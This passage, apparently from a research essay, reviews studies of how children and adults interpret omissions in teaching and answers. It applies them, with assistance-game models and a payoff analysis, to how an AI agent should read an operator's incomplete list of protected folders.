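Play is an indirect measure of belief, since children might keep pulling the tube simply because an adult made it seem important. The interrupted group is the best check on this. Those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration as the lesson group, but found nearly twice as many other functions. They still spent more of their time on the squeaker than the accidental group did, so the adult's emphasis may have had some effect of its own.

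The statistics support less than Bonawitz and colleagues claim. Their test compares the lesson group's average with that of the comparison groups, so it can be significant even when the comparison groups differ a lot from one another. Bonawitz and colleagues say it is significant only if the lesson group differs from the comparison groups and those groups don't differ from one another. The comparison groups' playing times were not all alike in the first experiment, where the accidental group stopped almost as soon as the lesson group. The number of functions found is more consistent across the comparison groups, but they differ from the lesson group by only about half a function per child.

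It is also uncertain why a lesson to a parent had less effect. The children may have assumed that adults know more about toys, or less, and the experiment doesn't show which. They may also have paid less attention to a familiar parent than to an unfamiliar child. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule that out, but they note that the children learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

Younger children show the basic effect too. In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues tested 77 American two-year-olds, who explored a toy less widely after a lesson than after an interrupted demonstration, an accidental demonstration or no demonstration. The study also tested Yucatec Mayan two-year-olds, who learn mostly by watching others.

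### After a teacher proves incomplete

The children who got the lesson were wrong about the toy because they applied a pedagogic reading to an adult who was deliberately withholding information. In *Sins of omission*, Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014) studied what children do when they discover such an omission.

In a study described in MIT News' *The whole truth*, children aged six and seven first played with a toy until they had found everything it did. One group's toy had four buttons, which worked a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music. The other group's toy was nearly identical but had only the button for the wind-up mechanism. The children then watched a puppet teacher show a puppet pupil only the wind-up mechanism, and rated how helpful the teacher had been on a scale up to 20. The lesson was the same for both groups, but children who knew about the other three functions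 gave much lower ratings.

In *Knowing what he could have shown*, Gweon and Asaba (2015) repeated the comparison with 28 children of the same age, each of whom rated both kinds of teacher. On average, they gave 15.3 to the teacher who had shown everything and 8.3 to the one who had left out three functions. Four- and five-year-olds were less consistent, and marked the incomplete teacher down only if they had already seen a complete one. Five-year-olds who saw the incomplete teacher first gave both teachers about 15.3. So children seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out several years before they can reliably tell that an omission was misleading. Gweon and Asaba suggest that the younger children have trouble imagining what else the teacher could have shown.

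The second experiment in *Sins of omission* is more relevant to an agent because it measured how children responded to the same teacher's next lesson. Six-year-olds explored a toy and saw a teacher demonstrate it either completely or incompletely. The teacher then demonstrated one of a new toy's four functions. Both groups saw the same demonstration of the new toy, but the children who had seen the teacher leave something out earlier explored it more broadly. They no longer took being shown only one function as a sign that there were no others to find.

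A learner can therefore rely less on the exhaustive reading for a particular person, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four repliers in five are careful and leave out a relevant item one time in twenty, while the rest leave it out half the time. A learner who can't tell the two types apart should use the average omission rate, *q* = 0.14. If the odds on a further item were even before the reply, the learner should take silence to mean there is nothing more with probability 0.88. Now the learner catches the replier in an omission. Most omissions come from careless people, so the probability that this replier is careful drops from 4/5 to 2/7. That raises *q* to 0.37, and the next time the replier is silent, the same calculation gives only 0.73. The learner can still trust what the replier does say as much as before.

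The children could make this correction because they had explored the first toy themselves and knew what was missing. An agent usually can't check a list this way, and may learn that it was incomplete only when somebody complains about a missing file or the operator adds an item later.

People leave things out for different reasons, and adults take the reason into account. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, showed 1,024 online participants a cartoon of a teacher who discovers some or all of the functions of a four-button device and then demonstrates it to someone else. Two functions were useful (the time and the weather) and two were not (a beep and a spoken "hello"). Participants rated the teacher higher when he showed more functions and lower when he knew more than he showed. Whether he showed the useful functions affected his rating only if he had held something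 back.

These judgements were partly a result of prompting. Adults can allow for a teacher's ignorance, but they don't always do so unprompted. Participants rated the teacher before and after answering questions about what he knew and intended. Those who had seen a teacher demonstrate the only function he knew raised their rating by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also excluded 462 people, nearly a third of those they recruited, for failing checks on what the teacher had discovered and taught.

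### Reading an operator's list

None of these studies involved a typed reply or a software agent, so they apply to an operator's list only by analogy. The conditions below come from analysis rather than experiment. Suppose an agent is clearing a server with ten folders and asks, "Which folders must I leave alone?" The operator replies, "Contracts and payroll." An exhaustive reading permits the agent to delete the other eight.

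The operator's silence about those eight folders is good evidence only if the operator knew all the folders that matter, understood the question as a request for all of them, thought a complete answer was worth the effort, and wanted the agent to have it.

The adult in the accidental group lacked knowledge. An operator may know all about payroll but have never heard of a folder that another team created for nightly exports. The knowledge condition can fail for one folder and hold for the rest, so an agent that knows who created each folder can give less weight to the operator's silence about the folders the operator may not know.

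An operator can also read the question more narrowly than the agent meant it. "Which folders must I leave alone?" could be taken as a request for only the most important folders, or only those the agent wouldn't already know about. An operator who assumes no agent would touch the system folder has no reason to name it. The children who watched a lesson meant for their parent faced a similar difficulty, since the teacher had chosen it for somebody who might know different things.

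The effort condition is the easiest to put into numbers, because the model in *Not by number alone* includes the cost of each demonstration. In that model, the probability that a teacher chooses a particular set of demonstrations is proportional to $e^{wU-C}$. Here *U* is the total value of the functions shown, *C* is the total cost of showing them, and *w* is how much the teacher cares about the learner. Values and costs both add up across functions, so the model implies a separate probability of omission for each one. For an item with value *V* and cost *c*,

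$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,wV-c}}$$

Suppose there is an even chance that an item doesn't matter. If the weighted value *wV* exceeds the cost by 2, *q* is 0.12, and silence raises that chance to 0.89. If value and cost are equal, silence raises it only to 0.67. If the cost is greater by 2, silence raises it to 0.53, which is hardly better than not asking. Silence is therefore the weakest evidence for the items the operator cares about least, and for a hurried operator it is weak evidence for nearly everything. An interruption also weakens the evidence from silence for everything the operator had yet to mention. If the agent can tell that the operator was called away in the middle of a reply, it should withdraw the exhaustive reading for all eight folders.

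But a short reply can come from consideration rather than low effort. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz point out in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* that information a novice needs can be superfluous for somebody who already knows the subject. An operator who has worked with the agent for months may be considerate in this way, not mentioning a folder because they assume the agent remembers it.

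When the experimenter played with the toy for her own pleasure, she wasn't trying to inform anyone. An agent is in the same situation if it finds "careful with payroll" in a message between two colleagues. The message is good evidence about payroll but almost none about the other folders, because its author wasn't trying to tell the agent which folders matter.

All four conditions are hard to meet at once. Suppose each holds independently 90% of the time, and the operator leaves out a protected folder exactly when at least one fails. All four then hold only 66% of the time, so *q* is 0.34. Starting from even odds, silence about a folder raises the belief that it is unprotected to 0.74. That is about the same as the literal reading of "the database" in the storage example, even though this operator is usually trying to give a complete answer.

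An operator can make the exhaustive reading explicit by adding the word "only". Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, describe an earlier experiment in which children looked at a picture of a cat, a cow and a dog, all asleep. Four-year-olds accepted the sentence "the cat and the cow are sleeping", but children rejected "only the cat and the cow are sleeping". Similarly, an operator who answers "only contracts and payroll" states that the list is complete, which the bare list only suggests. The agent then no longer has to guess how the operator took the question or how much effort went into the answer. However, an operator who has never heard of the nightly exports can sincerely say "only" and be wrong.

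## How people answer questions

The adults in the toy experiments set out to teach, and an operator who is asked for a list at least knows that the agent wants one. Most people who are asked a question aren't trying to teach. A shopkeeper who is asked by phone "Do you close before seven tonight?" wants to help the caller and get back to work. Experiments on everyday questions suggest that people guess what the asker is trying to do and choose an answer for that purpose. This falls between giving any true answer that fits the question, which would suit the literal reading, and trying to convey the whole truth, which would suit the pedagogic one.

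### Shopkeepers on the telephone

For *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), Clark had a 23-year-old woman phone 950 merchants in the San Francisco area, ask each a question a customer might ask, and write down the reply word for word. He wanted to know when people answer the literal question and when they respond to the request behind it. Many of the questions could be answered with a plain yes or no, so the replies show how often people say only that.

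| Question | Merchants | Yes or no only | Yes or no, plus information | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 30 | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5 (or $6)? | 100 | 22% | 31% | 46% |
| Do you accept Master Charge cards? | 32 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Do you accept American Express cards? | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Do you accept credit cards? | 45 | 44% | 38% | 16% |
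| Do you accept any kinds of credit cards? | 39 | 10% | 56% | 33% |
| Do you accept any other credit cards? | 50 | 2% | 8% | 88% |

The "information" is the closing time, the price of the whiskey or the names of the cards. A fifth is a bottle size. The card rows count only restaurants that could truthfully say yes, and the caller asked the last question only if the restaurant had already said yes to Master Charge or American Express.

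Most merchants gave the caller more information than the first two questions required. "Yes" would have been a true and complete answer to "Do you close before seven tonight?", but 84% gave the closing time. Some even went to some trouble to provide the extra information. In the experiment with the whiskey question, 36% of the merchants asked about a price had to leave the phone to look it up, and they did so as often for the yes/no question as for a direct request for the price.

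The five card questions have the same form, but the share of restaurants that named their cards runs from none to 96%, so the restaurateurs weren't just in the habit of saying more. In Clark's explanation, the restaurateur infers from the wording which cards the caller probably has, and then which answer would let her decide where to eat. A caller who owns one card will ask about that card, so "yes" tells her all she needs. A caller who owns all five cards then in use in Palo Alto can ask about "credit cards" in general. "Any kinds of credit cards" suggests that she owns several but not all of them, and needs to check whether the restaurant accepts one of hers.

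The restaurants' answers give little support for reading a short reply as exhaustive. All 52 restaurants that said yes to Master Charge or American Express also took other cards, but 50 didn't mention them, so the chance *q* of leaving out the other cards was about 0.96. If the caller had thought it equally likely that a restaurant took only her card or took others too, a bare "yes" should raise her belief that it took no others from 0.50 to just 0.51, by the formula 1/(1 + *q*).

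After "Do you accept credit cards?" (or "any kinds of credit cards?"), the same bare "yes" meant nearly the opposite. Every restaurant that took only one card named it, while only 60% of those that took all five said which cards they took. A caller who heard only "yes" could infer that the restaurant took more than one card. Clark's explanation is that a bare "yes" to this question suggests that any major card will do, so a restaurant with a short list had to give it to avoid misleading the caller. Some of the difference could come from the effort of reciting five names, but most of the restaurateurs who took all five and said so used a short phrase such as "all major credit cards". A replier model that assigns a fixed meaning to a bare "yes" would therefore be wrong on one of these two questions.

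Restaurants also volunteered more information when the answer was no. When a restaurant didn't take the card the caller had named, about a third of the replies went on to say which cards it did take, or that it took none. Sixteen restaurants said no when asked about credit cards in general, and 38% of them mentioned personal checks. None of the replies that amounted to a yes mentioned checks, though doing so would have been just as truthful. A few restaurateurs corrected an assumption the caller hadn't stated, for example by saying that they took credit cards but were closed that night.

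### Telling the time

People adapt the precision of an answer as well as its length. If a stranger asks the time at 3:08, people usually answer "ten past three", which is strictly false. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) asked in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* whether people round to save themselves effort or to make the answer easier for the asker to use.

In their first experiment, they asked male science students at a Paris university for the time, because many of them wore digital watches. Reading 3:08 off a digital watch is easier than rounding it, so someone who only wanted to save effort wouldn't round. The researchers couldn't see the times on the watches, so they estimated rounding from the answers. A fifth of unrounded times are multiples of five anyway, so if a share *s* of the answers are multiples of five, the share of people who round is (*s* − 0.2)/0.8.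 By this measure, 97% of the students with analogue watches rounded, as did 57% of those with digital ones.

The second experiment took place in a shopping centre in Lille, with 91 people who wore analogue watches. The experimenter showed half of them a watch and said it was going wrong before he asked for the time. In that group, 49% rounded their answers, compared with 94% of the others. In a third experiment, the asker mentioned an appointment. About 97% of people rounded when the appointment was still some way off, but only about 75% did when it was close and each minute mattered more.

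The Lille result can be turned into a model of the replier. Suppose that people who round go to the nearest multiple of five, and that the asker has no idea of the minute. "Ten past three" could then mean any minute from 3:08 to 3:12. When 94% of people round, the probability that it is exactly 3:10 is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.94), or 21%. When the asker has shown that he is setting a watch, the probability is 34%, because only about half of the people asked this way rounded. He then has more reason to trust the reply's last digit, though still not much.

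Both the literal and the pedagogic reading assume that the replier says something true, so they handle rounding poorly. If someone rounds 3:08 to 3:10, an agent that rules out every hypothesis the reply contradicts would rule out the correct time. A replier model for times, file sizes or prices has to give some probability to answers that are only approximately true.

A later study of requests for the time, *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (2008), reports four further experiments with real-life answers. It also argues that the words and pauses around the number, such as "almost", "uh" and "um", help the listener interpret the answer. Typed messages lose the pauses, though they can still include words like "almost".

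### From the question to the goal to the answer

*Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) presents a mathematical model of this kind of reasoning. It uses the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers choose words by imagining how those words will change a listener's beliefs. In the model, the answerer first works out what the asker probably wants to know, then looks for a true answer that serves that goal.

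Write *g* for a possible goal. The answerer infers the goal from the question by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{question}) \;\propto\; P(\text{question} \mid g)\,P(g)$$

The prior *P(g)* covers what the answerer knew before hearing the question, such as why people usually phone liquor stores. The other factor needs a model of the asker, who prefers questions that will bring in a lot of information about the goal at little cost:

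$$P(\text{question} \mid g) \;\propto\; e^{\,I_g(\text{question}) \,-\, C(\text{question})}$$

Here *I_g* is the information about *g* that the asker expects from the reply, measured by how much the reply would shift the asker's beliefs, and *C* is the effort of asking, which might depend on the question's length. The answerer imagines an asker who expects only a plain answer to the question as worded, so that the two don't reason about each other forever.

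The answerer then scores each possible answer *a*. If *w* is the true state of the world,

$$P(a \mid \text{question}, w) \;\propto\; P(a)\sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{question})\,P_g(w \mid \text{question}, a)$$

The last factor is how strongly the asker would believe, after hearing *a*, the part of the truth that matters for goal *g*. The sum averages this over the goals the asker might have. *P(a)* is the answerer's initial preference for *a*, which is lower for answers that take more effort. As in the pedagogical sampling equations, an exponent can make the answerer favour the best-scoring answers more strongly.

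Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent asks its operator, "Is the exports folder in use?", and it is. The agent knows that exactly one of five folders is free to delete, and the operator knows that it is the old logs folder. The agent may want to know only about the exports folder, or it may be looking for a folder to delete. A bare "yes" fully serves the first goal, but an agent with the second goal would still have four folders to choose from and would give the right one a probability of 1/4. "Yes, but the old logs can go" fully serves both goals. Because the longer answer takes more typing, assume that the operator's starting preference for it is half as strong as for the bare "yes".

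If the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has the wider goal, "yes" scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925 and the longer answer scores 0.5, so the operator mentions the old logs 35% of the time. If the operator puts that chance at 90%, "yes" scores only 0.325, and the operator mentions the old logs 61% of the time. The difference comes only from the operator's guess about the agent's goal, because the operator's knowledge, effort and goodwill are the same in both cases.

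A pedagogic replier would try to convey which folder is free, whatever the agent's purpose in asking seemed to be. The operator in this example tries to convey what the agent seems to need, and may stay silent about the rest. Both would behave alike if the operator correctly saw that the agent needs the whole truth. But if the operator guesses too narrowly what the agent needs, an agent that reads the reply pedagogically will treat the silence as evidence about the folders, when much of it reflects the operator's guess.

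Hawkins and colleagues compare this answerer, which they call pragmatic, with two simpler ones. The "explicit" answerer tries to be informative about exactly what the asker asked. The "literal" answerer favours answers that convey more about the whole state of the world, without considering which part the asker cares about. Despite its name, this answerer is closer to a pedagogic replier than to a literal one, although the listener it imagines only rules out the possibilities that the answer excludes.

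### A game with four gates

The three models were tested in an online game in which a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale hide behind four gates. One player has to find a particular animal and may ask one question. The other knows where the animals are and replies by opening one gate. The asker can choose only from "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" and "animal?", so a player looking for the poodle can't ask for it directly.

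The dalmatian and the poodle are equally correct answers to "dog?", but a player who wanted the dalmatian could have asked for it by name. If both goals are equally common, and nine in ten players who want the poodle would ask "dog?" but only one in ten who want the dalmatian would, then a player who asks "dog?" wants the poodle with probability 0.9. By the same reasoning, "pet?" suggests the cat and "animal?" suggests the whale.

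The analysis included 114 of the 125 participants, each of whom played both asker and answerer. As answerers, they strongly preferred the poodle after "dog?", and they also favoured the cat after "pet?" and the whale after "animal?". The pragmatic model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the explicit model. The model in which answerers only try to convey the state of the world predicted no preference, because opening any gate leaves six of the 24 possible arrangements of the animals, making every gate equally informative about the whole arrangement. Participants' answers followed the asker's interests, which is direct evidence against the idea that people answer to teach as much of the truth as possible.

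The asker's side of the theory has less support. Both the explicit and the pragmatic models fitted the questions people asked, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.99. Hawkins and colleagues ran a second game with 40 usable participants to distinguish between the models. Somebody who wanted the poodle could ask only "dalmatian?" or "cat?", and "cat?" is the better choice if the answerer can work out why it was asked. People leaned towards "cat?" overall (p = 0.058), but not on their first turn. They seem to need some practice before they rely on the answerer to work out the reason for a question.

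The instructions also told answerers to be as helpful as possible and to keep the asker's constraints in mind. An earlier version of the game emphasized those constraints less, and its data looked like a mixture of explicit and pragmatic answerers, though that version had other problems too. An operator who doesn't know why an agent worded its question as it did is probably more like the answerers in that earlier version.

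The model's other test is weaker than it looks. In one of Clark's experiments, a caller asked 100 liquor merchants whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5. She first told half of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon, and the other half that she had $5 to spend. Hawkins and colleagues write that merchants gave an exact price more often after the bourbon opening, and their model predicts this, with a probability of 0.18 against 0.11. But Clark's figures show almost no difference, with 68% giving the price after the bourbon opening and 66% after the $5 one. The larger change was in the share who said yes or no, with or without a price, which rose from 48% after the bourbon opening to 66% after the $5 one. The model therefore predicts a difference in prices that barely appeared, and far too few prices overall. Part of the reason is that it allows either a yes/no or a price but not both,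 while 20% of merchants gave both after the bourbon opening and 34% did after the $5 one.

### What people add to a "no"

In real conversations, askers can usually say what they want and answerers can say more than one thing. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, let people type any answer they liked. In one story, the reader works in a café that has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" In every story, the requested item was unavailable, so the shortest correct answer was "no".

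For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 162 people online and dropped four. Each participant read four of 30 short stories and typed a reply. The most common reply offered only the item that the researchers had picked as the best substitute, here the iced coffee. The fitted statistical model implies that for every 100 replies of this kind, there were about 35 others that included a merely similar item such as the soda, about 19 that listed everything, and fewer than one that offered only the Chardonnay.

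The second experiment, with 119 people after exclusions, tested whether this result could just mean that people name whatever is most like the thing requested. It put the same options into two different situations. Each story had one item that most resembled the requested one, and two others that suited one situation each. The items people mentioned changed with the asker's problem, whereas people going by resemblance should have given the same answer in both situations.

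| Reply in the second experiment | Share |
|---|---|
| Only the option best suited to the situation | 33% |
| Other replies with one or more related options | 33% |
| The option most like the requested item | 10% |
| Every option | 3% |
| A bare "no" | 8% |
| Other, such as a reason or a question in return | 13% |

Only 8% stopped at "no", so most people weren't replying literally in the everyday sense of answering only the question asked. But only 3% gave the full list, and at least 84% of replies left out something the asker could have had. A customer who took "no, but we have iced coffee" as a complete list of what the café had would wrongly conclude that it had no soda. The reply would still be good evidence that the café had nothing better for her purpose than iced coffee, which is all the answerer was trying to tell her.

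People are probably less helpful in ordinary replies than they were in this study, because the participants had all the options on screen, were told to be helpful, and had read a description of the asker's situation. On the other hand, they couldn't copy and paste, so a full list meant more typing. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this effort may be one reason why people listed everything much less often than language models did. Without an example to follow, OpenAI's GPT-3 listed every option in 42% of its replies to the second set of stories and never gave a bare "no". With an example of a good reply, it stopped listing everything and picked out the best option more often than people had. These models are now several generations old, but the results are still a reason to check any simulated user, since one that lists everything would make the exhaustive reading look safer than it is.

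### When software asks the question

In all of these studies, people were answering another person or a character in a story. The studies therefore don't show how long or complete operators' replies to an agent are, how often operators refuse or ignore its questions, or whether they answer differently because the asker is a machine. The closest figure to an error rate comes from Tsvilodub and colleagues, who discarded the 3% to 4% of replies that wrongly said the requested item was available. A busy operator answering from memory could easily make more errors.

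The goal-based model suggests three reasons people might answer a machine differently than they would a person. An operator may have little idea what an agent is trying to do, especially if its question comes up in the middle of a long task, and so may answer only the literal question. People who round the time do so partly to spare the listener effort, and an operator may see no need to do that for software. An operator may also assume that the agent can look up everything else itself, and so see no point in adding anything. These are hypotheses, and the one about rounding predicts more exact answers from operators, while the other two predict shorter ones.

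The agent can at least control how much its question reveals about why it is asking. The restaurants gave the caller a list when her wording suggested that she needed one, and people in Lille gave the exact minute more often when they could see a watch that needed setting. By analogy, an agent that asks "When does the nightly job finish?" should expect a round number. If it adds that it will restart the server as soon as the job ends, the operator has a reason to be exact, or to mention that the job sometimes overruns. Likewise, "Is the exports folder in use?" invites a bare "yes". The operator can see which other facts would help if the agent instead asks, "I need to free 50 GB. Is the exports folder in use, or is there something better to delete?"

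A stated purpose doesn't guarantee a longer answer. Merchants who heard that the caller had $5 to spend were no more likely to give the price, and slightly more of them answered only yes or no, which was all she seemed to need. So the agent should state the decision it is about to make, in enough detail for the operator to see what could go wrong with it. It should also record the purpose with the answer. If an operator lists the folders that tonight's software build needs, the list is some evidence that the build can do without the other folders, but much weaker evidence that nobody needs them. An agent that reuses the list next week to decide what to delete would be relying on an answer to a different question.

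## Which reading is safer in an assistance game

An agent that can't tell whether its operator is teaching it or just answering still has to pick a reading. People do some of each, so either reading will sometimes be wrong. How much a wrong reading matters depends on what the agent does next. An agent that puts the probability of intent A at 90% when it should be 75% loses nothing if it would have left the backups alone at either figure. Comparing the two mistakes therefore requires a model that includes actions and payoffs as well as beliefs.

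### One payoff, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a model, which later papers call an *assistance game*. A human H and a robot R act in the same world. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. After each round both players receive the same reward *r*, which depends on θ, the state of the world *s* and the two actions. Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what that player knows. The payoff of a pair of policies is

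$$U(H,R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the average runs over the possible values of θ and any chance events.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, the robot watches a person and infers which reward would explain their behaviour. The method reads actions literally, because it assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. That assumption tends to fail in an assistance game, where the person benefits when the robot understands them and so has a reason to teach it.

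Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a robot that makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Working for herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1, but the robot concludes that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, though somebody working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly.

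### The cooking task

If people are going to teach, it seems natural to build a robot that expects it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, made this case with a model of the human adapted from the pedagogical sampling equations. The human chooses an action with probability

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \;\propto\; e^{\,\beta\, Q(s,\, b,\, a_H,\, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

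Here *b* is the robot's current belief about θ, *Q* is the payoff the team can expect after this action, and β measures how reliably the human picks good actions. The robot uses the same formula as its likelihood in Bayes' rule. *Q* and the change in the robot's belief depend on each other, so a program has to solve for both together. This human wants the task done and teaches only as far as that helps, whereas the teacher in the pedagogical sampling equations wants the learner to believe the truth.

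Fisac and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where the human wants a particular meal but cannot or will not name it. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toast. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one run, the human wants soup, the robot initially expects salad, and the human waits on her second turn. A robot that reads her literally fails to work out that she wants soup. A robot that reads the same actions pedagogically reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it makes the soup.

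With four possible recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one the human wants, the success rates were:

| How the human chooses | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisily (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisily (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliably (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the robot's reading, because the human also changes from one column to the other. Part of the gain comes from the human being a better teacher, which an agent can't count on because it doesn't choose its operator.

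Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper mainly contributes a faster way to solve assistance games, which cut the computing time for a small cooking game with three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11. In their kitchen, the human and the robot each add one unit of an ingredient or nothing per turn, and earn 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. A literal human picks at random among the ingredients in her dish, even though bread and meat are in both dishes. A pedagogic human adds tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, because adding an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

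Malik and colleagues then paired each kind of human with each kind of robot, using three ingredients and four recipes. In the first column of results below, the human makes noisy choices and the robot expects noise. In the second, the human never errs and the robot expects no errors.

| Human | Robot's reading | Success, noisy human | Success, perfect human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 97% | 100% |
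| Pedagogic | Literal | 75% | 100% |
| Literal | Literal | 48% | 70% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 41% | 74% |

The human's behavior matters more here than the robot's reading of it. With a noisy human, the pedagogic reading gains 22 percentage points over the literal one if she is teaching and loses 7 or 8 if she isn't. With a perfect human who is teaching, the two readings do equally well. When she isn't teaching, the pedagogic reading comes out slightly ahead, which shouldn't happen if the literal robot responds to her as well as possible. But each run either succeeds or fails, so a gap of four or five points could easily be noise.

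Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that did not. Across all tasks, the student robot was only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes and no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. But each person tried each condition once, so the result for five recipes is based on 12 attempts per robot. Participants also knew which robot they were working with, whereas an operator rarely knows how an agent will interpret a reply.

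### Four pairings and a three-line proof

A year later, Milli and Dragan proved that the order of the four pairings in that table's noisy column holds in every game with a shared payoff, except that some pairings may tie.

Their proof builds the four players one at a time. It starts with any human policy and calls it H0, the literal human. The literal robot R0 is a *best response* to H0, meaning that no other robot policy earns more with that human:

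$$U(H_0, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R) \quad \text{for every robot policy } R$$

The pedagogic human H1 is an *improving response* to R0. She does at least as well with the literal robot as H0 did:

$$U(H_1, R_0) \ge U(H_0, R_0)$$

This asks less of her than a best response would. She can teach clumsily, or be irrational in any way at all, so long as she does no worse than if she hadn't tried. Finally, the pedagogic robot R1 is a best response to H1. The claim is that

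$$\underbrace{U(H_1,R_1)}_{\text{both pedagogic}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{U(H_1,R_0)}_{\text{only human pedagogic}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{U(H_0,R_0)}_{\text{both literal}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{U(H_0,R_1)}_{\text{only robot pedagogic}}$$

and each inequality takes one line:

1. R1 is a best response to H1, so with H1 it earns at least as much as R0 does. This gives U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0).
2. H1 is an improving response to R0, so with R0 she earns at least as much as H0 does. This gives U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0).
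3. R0 is a best response to H0, so with H0 it earns at least as much as R1 does. This gives U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The two mismatched pairs rank second and fourth, so reading a teacher literally never does worse than reading a non-teacher pedagogically, whatever the task.

Milli and Dragan write that the pedagogic robot with a literal human will "always do worse", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats the claim. The proof shows only that it will do no better, and ties are common because two robots with different beliefs often take the same action.

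The same argument works one level up, with H1 replacing the literal human and a human who anticipates R1 replacing the pedagogic one. It doesn't work across a gap of two levels. A human who has adapted to the pedagogic robot has improved her results with that robot, but nothing guarantees that a literal robot will interpret her correctly.

### Payoffs in the storage example

Nothing in the proof requires the human's move to be a physical action. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a "conversational assistance game", in which the user's policy gives the probability of each message, depending on the conversation so far and the user's intent. For a single question, the human policy is the replier model itself, P(reply | question, intent). The robot's policy takes the question and the reply and returns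 an action. The payoff is then

$$U(H,R) = \sum_{\text{intent}} P(\text{intent}) \sum_{\text{reply}} H(\text{reply} \mid \text{question}, \text{intent})\; G\big(R(\text{question}, \text{reply}),\, \text{intent}\big)$$

where *G* is what an action is worth under a given intent. To make a best response, the agent applies Bayes' rule with the right replier model and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. R0 is therefore an agent that reads literally and then acts sensibly, and R1 is one that reads pedagogically and does the same. If the agent also chooses what to ask, that choice is part of R, and the proof still applies.

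In the storage example, suppose deleting the backups scores 1 if the operator allows it and −*L* if not, and holding off scores 0. If the operator says "the backups" or "both", either agent knows to hold off. If the operator says "the database", deleting is worthwhile when the probability of A is above *L*/(1 + *L*). The literal reader puts that probability at 3/4, so it deletes only if *L* is below 3. The pedagogic reader puts it at 9/10, so it deletes only if *L* is below 9. The two therefore behave differently only when *L* is between 3 and 9.

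Take *L* = 5, so that losing backups the operator wanted is five times as bad as freeing the space is good. The literal reader holds off and earns 0 with either kind of operator. The pedagogic reader deletes after "the database". Half the operators have intent A and always give that reply, which contributes 1/2. The other half have intent B and say it with probability 1/9 if they are pedagogic or 1/3 if they are literal:

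$$U(H_1,R_1) = \tfrac12 - 5 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac19 = \tfrac29 \qquad\qquad U(H_0,R_1) = \tfrac12 - 5 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = -\tfrac13$$

| Operator | Agent's reading | What the agent does after "the database" | Payoff at *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | Deletes the backups | 2/9 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | Holds off | 0 |
| Literal | Literal | Holds off | 0 |
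| Literal | Pedagogic | Deletes the backups | −1/3 |

At *L* = 10 neither agent deletes, so all four payoffs are 0. At *L* = 2 both agents delete, and the payoff is 7/18 with a pedagogic operator and 1/6 with a literal one, whichever way the agent reads the reply.

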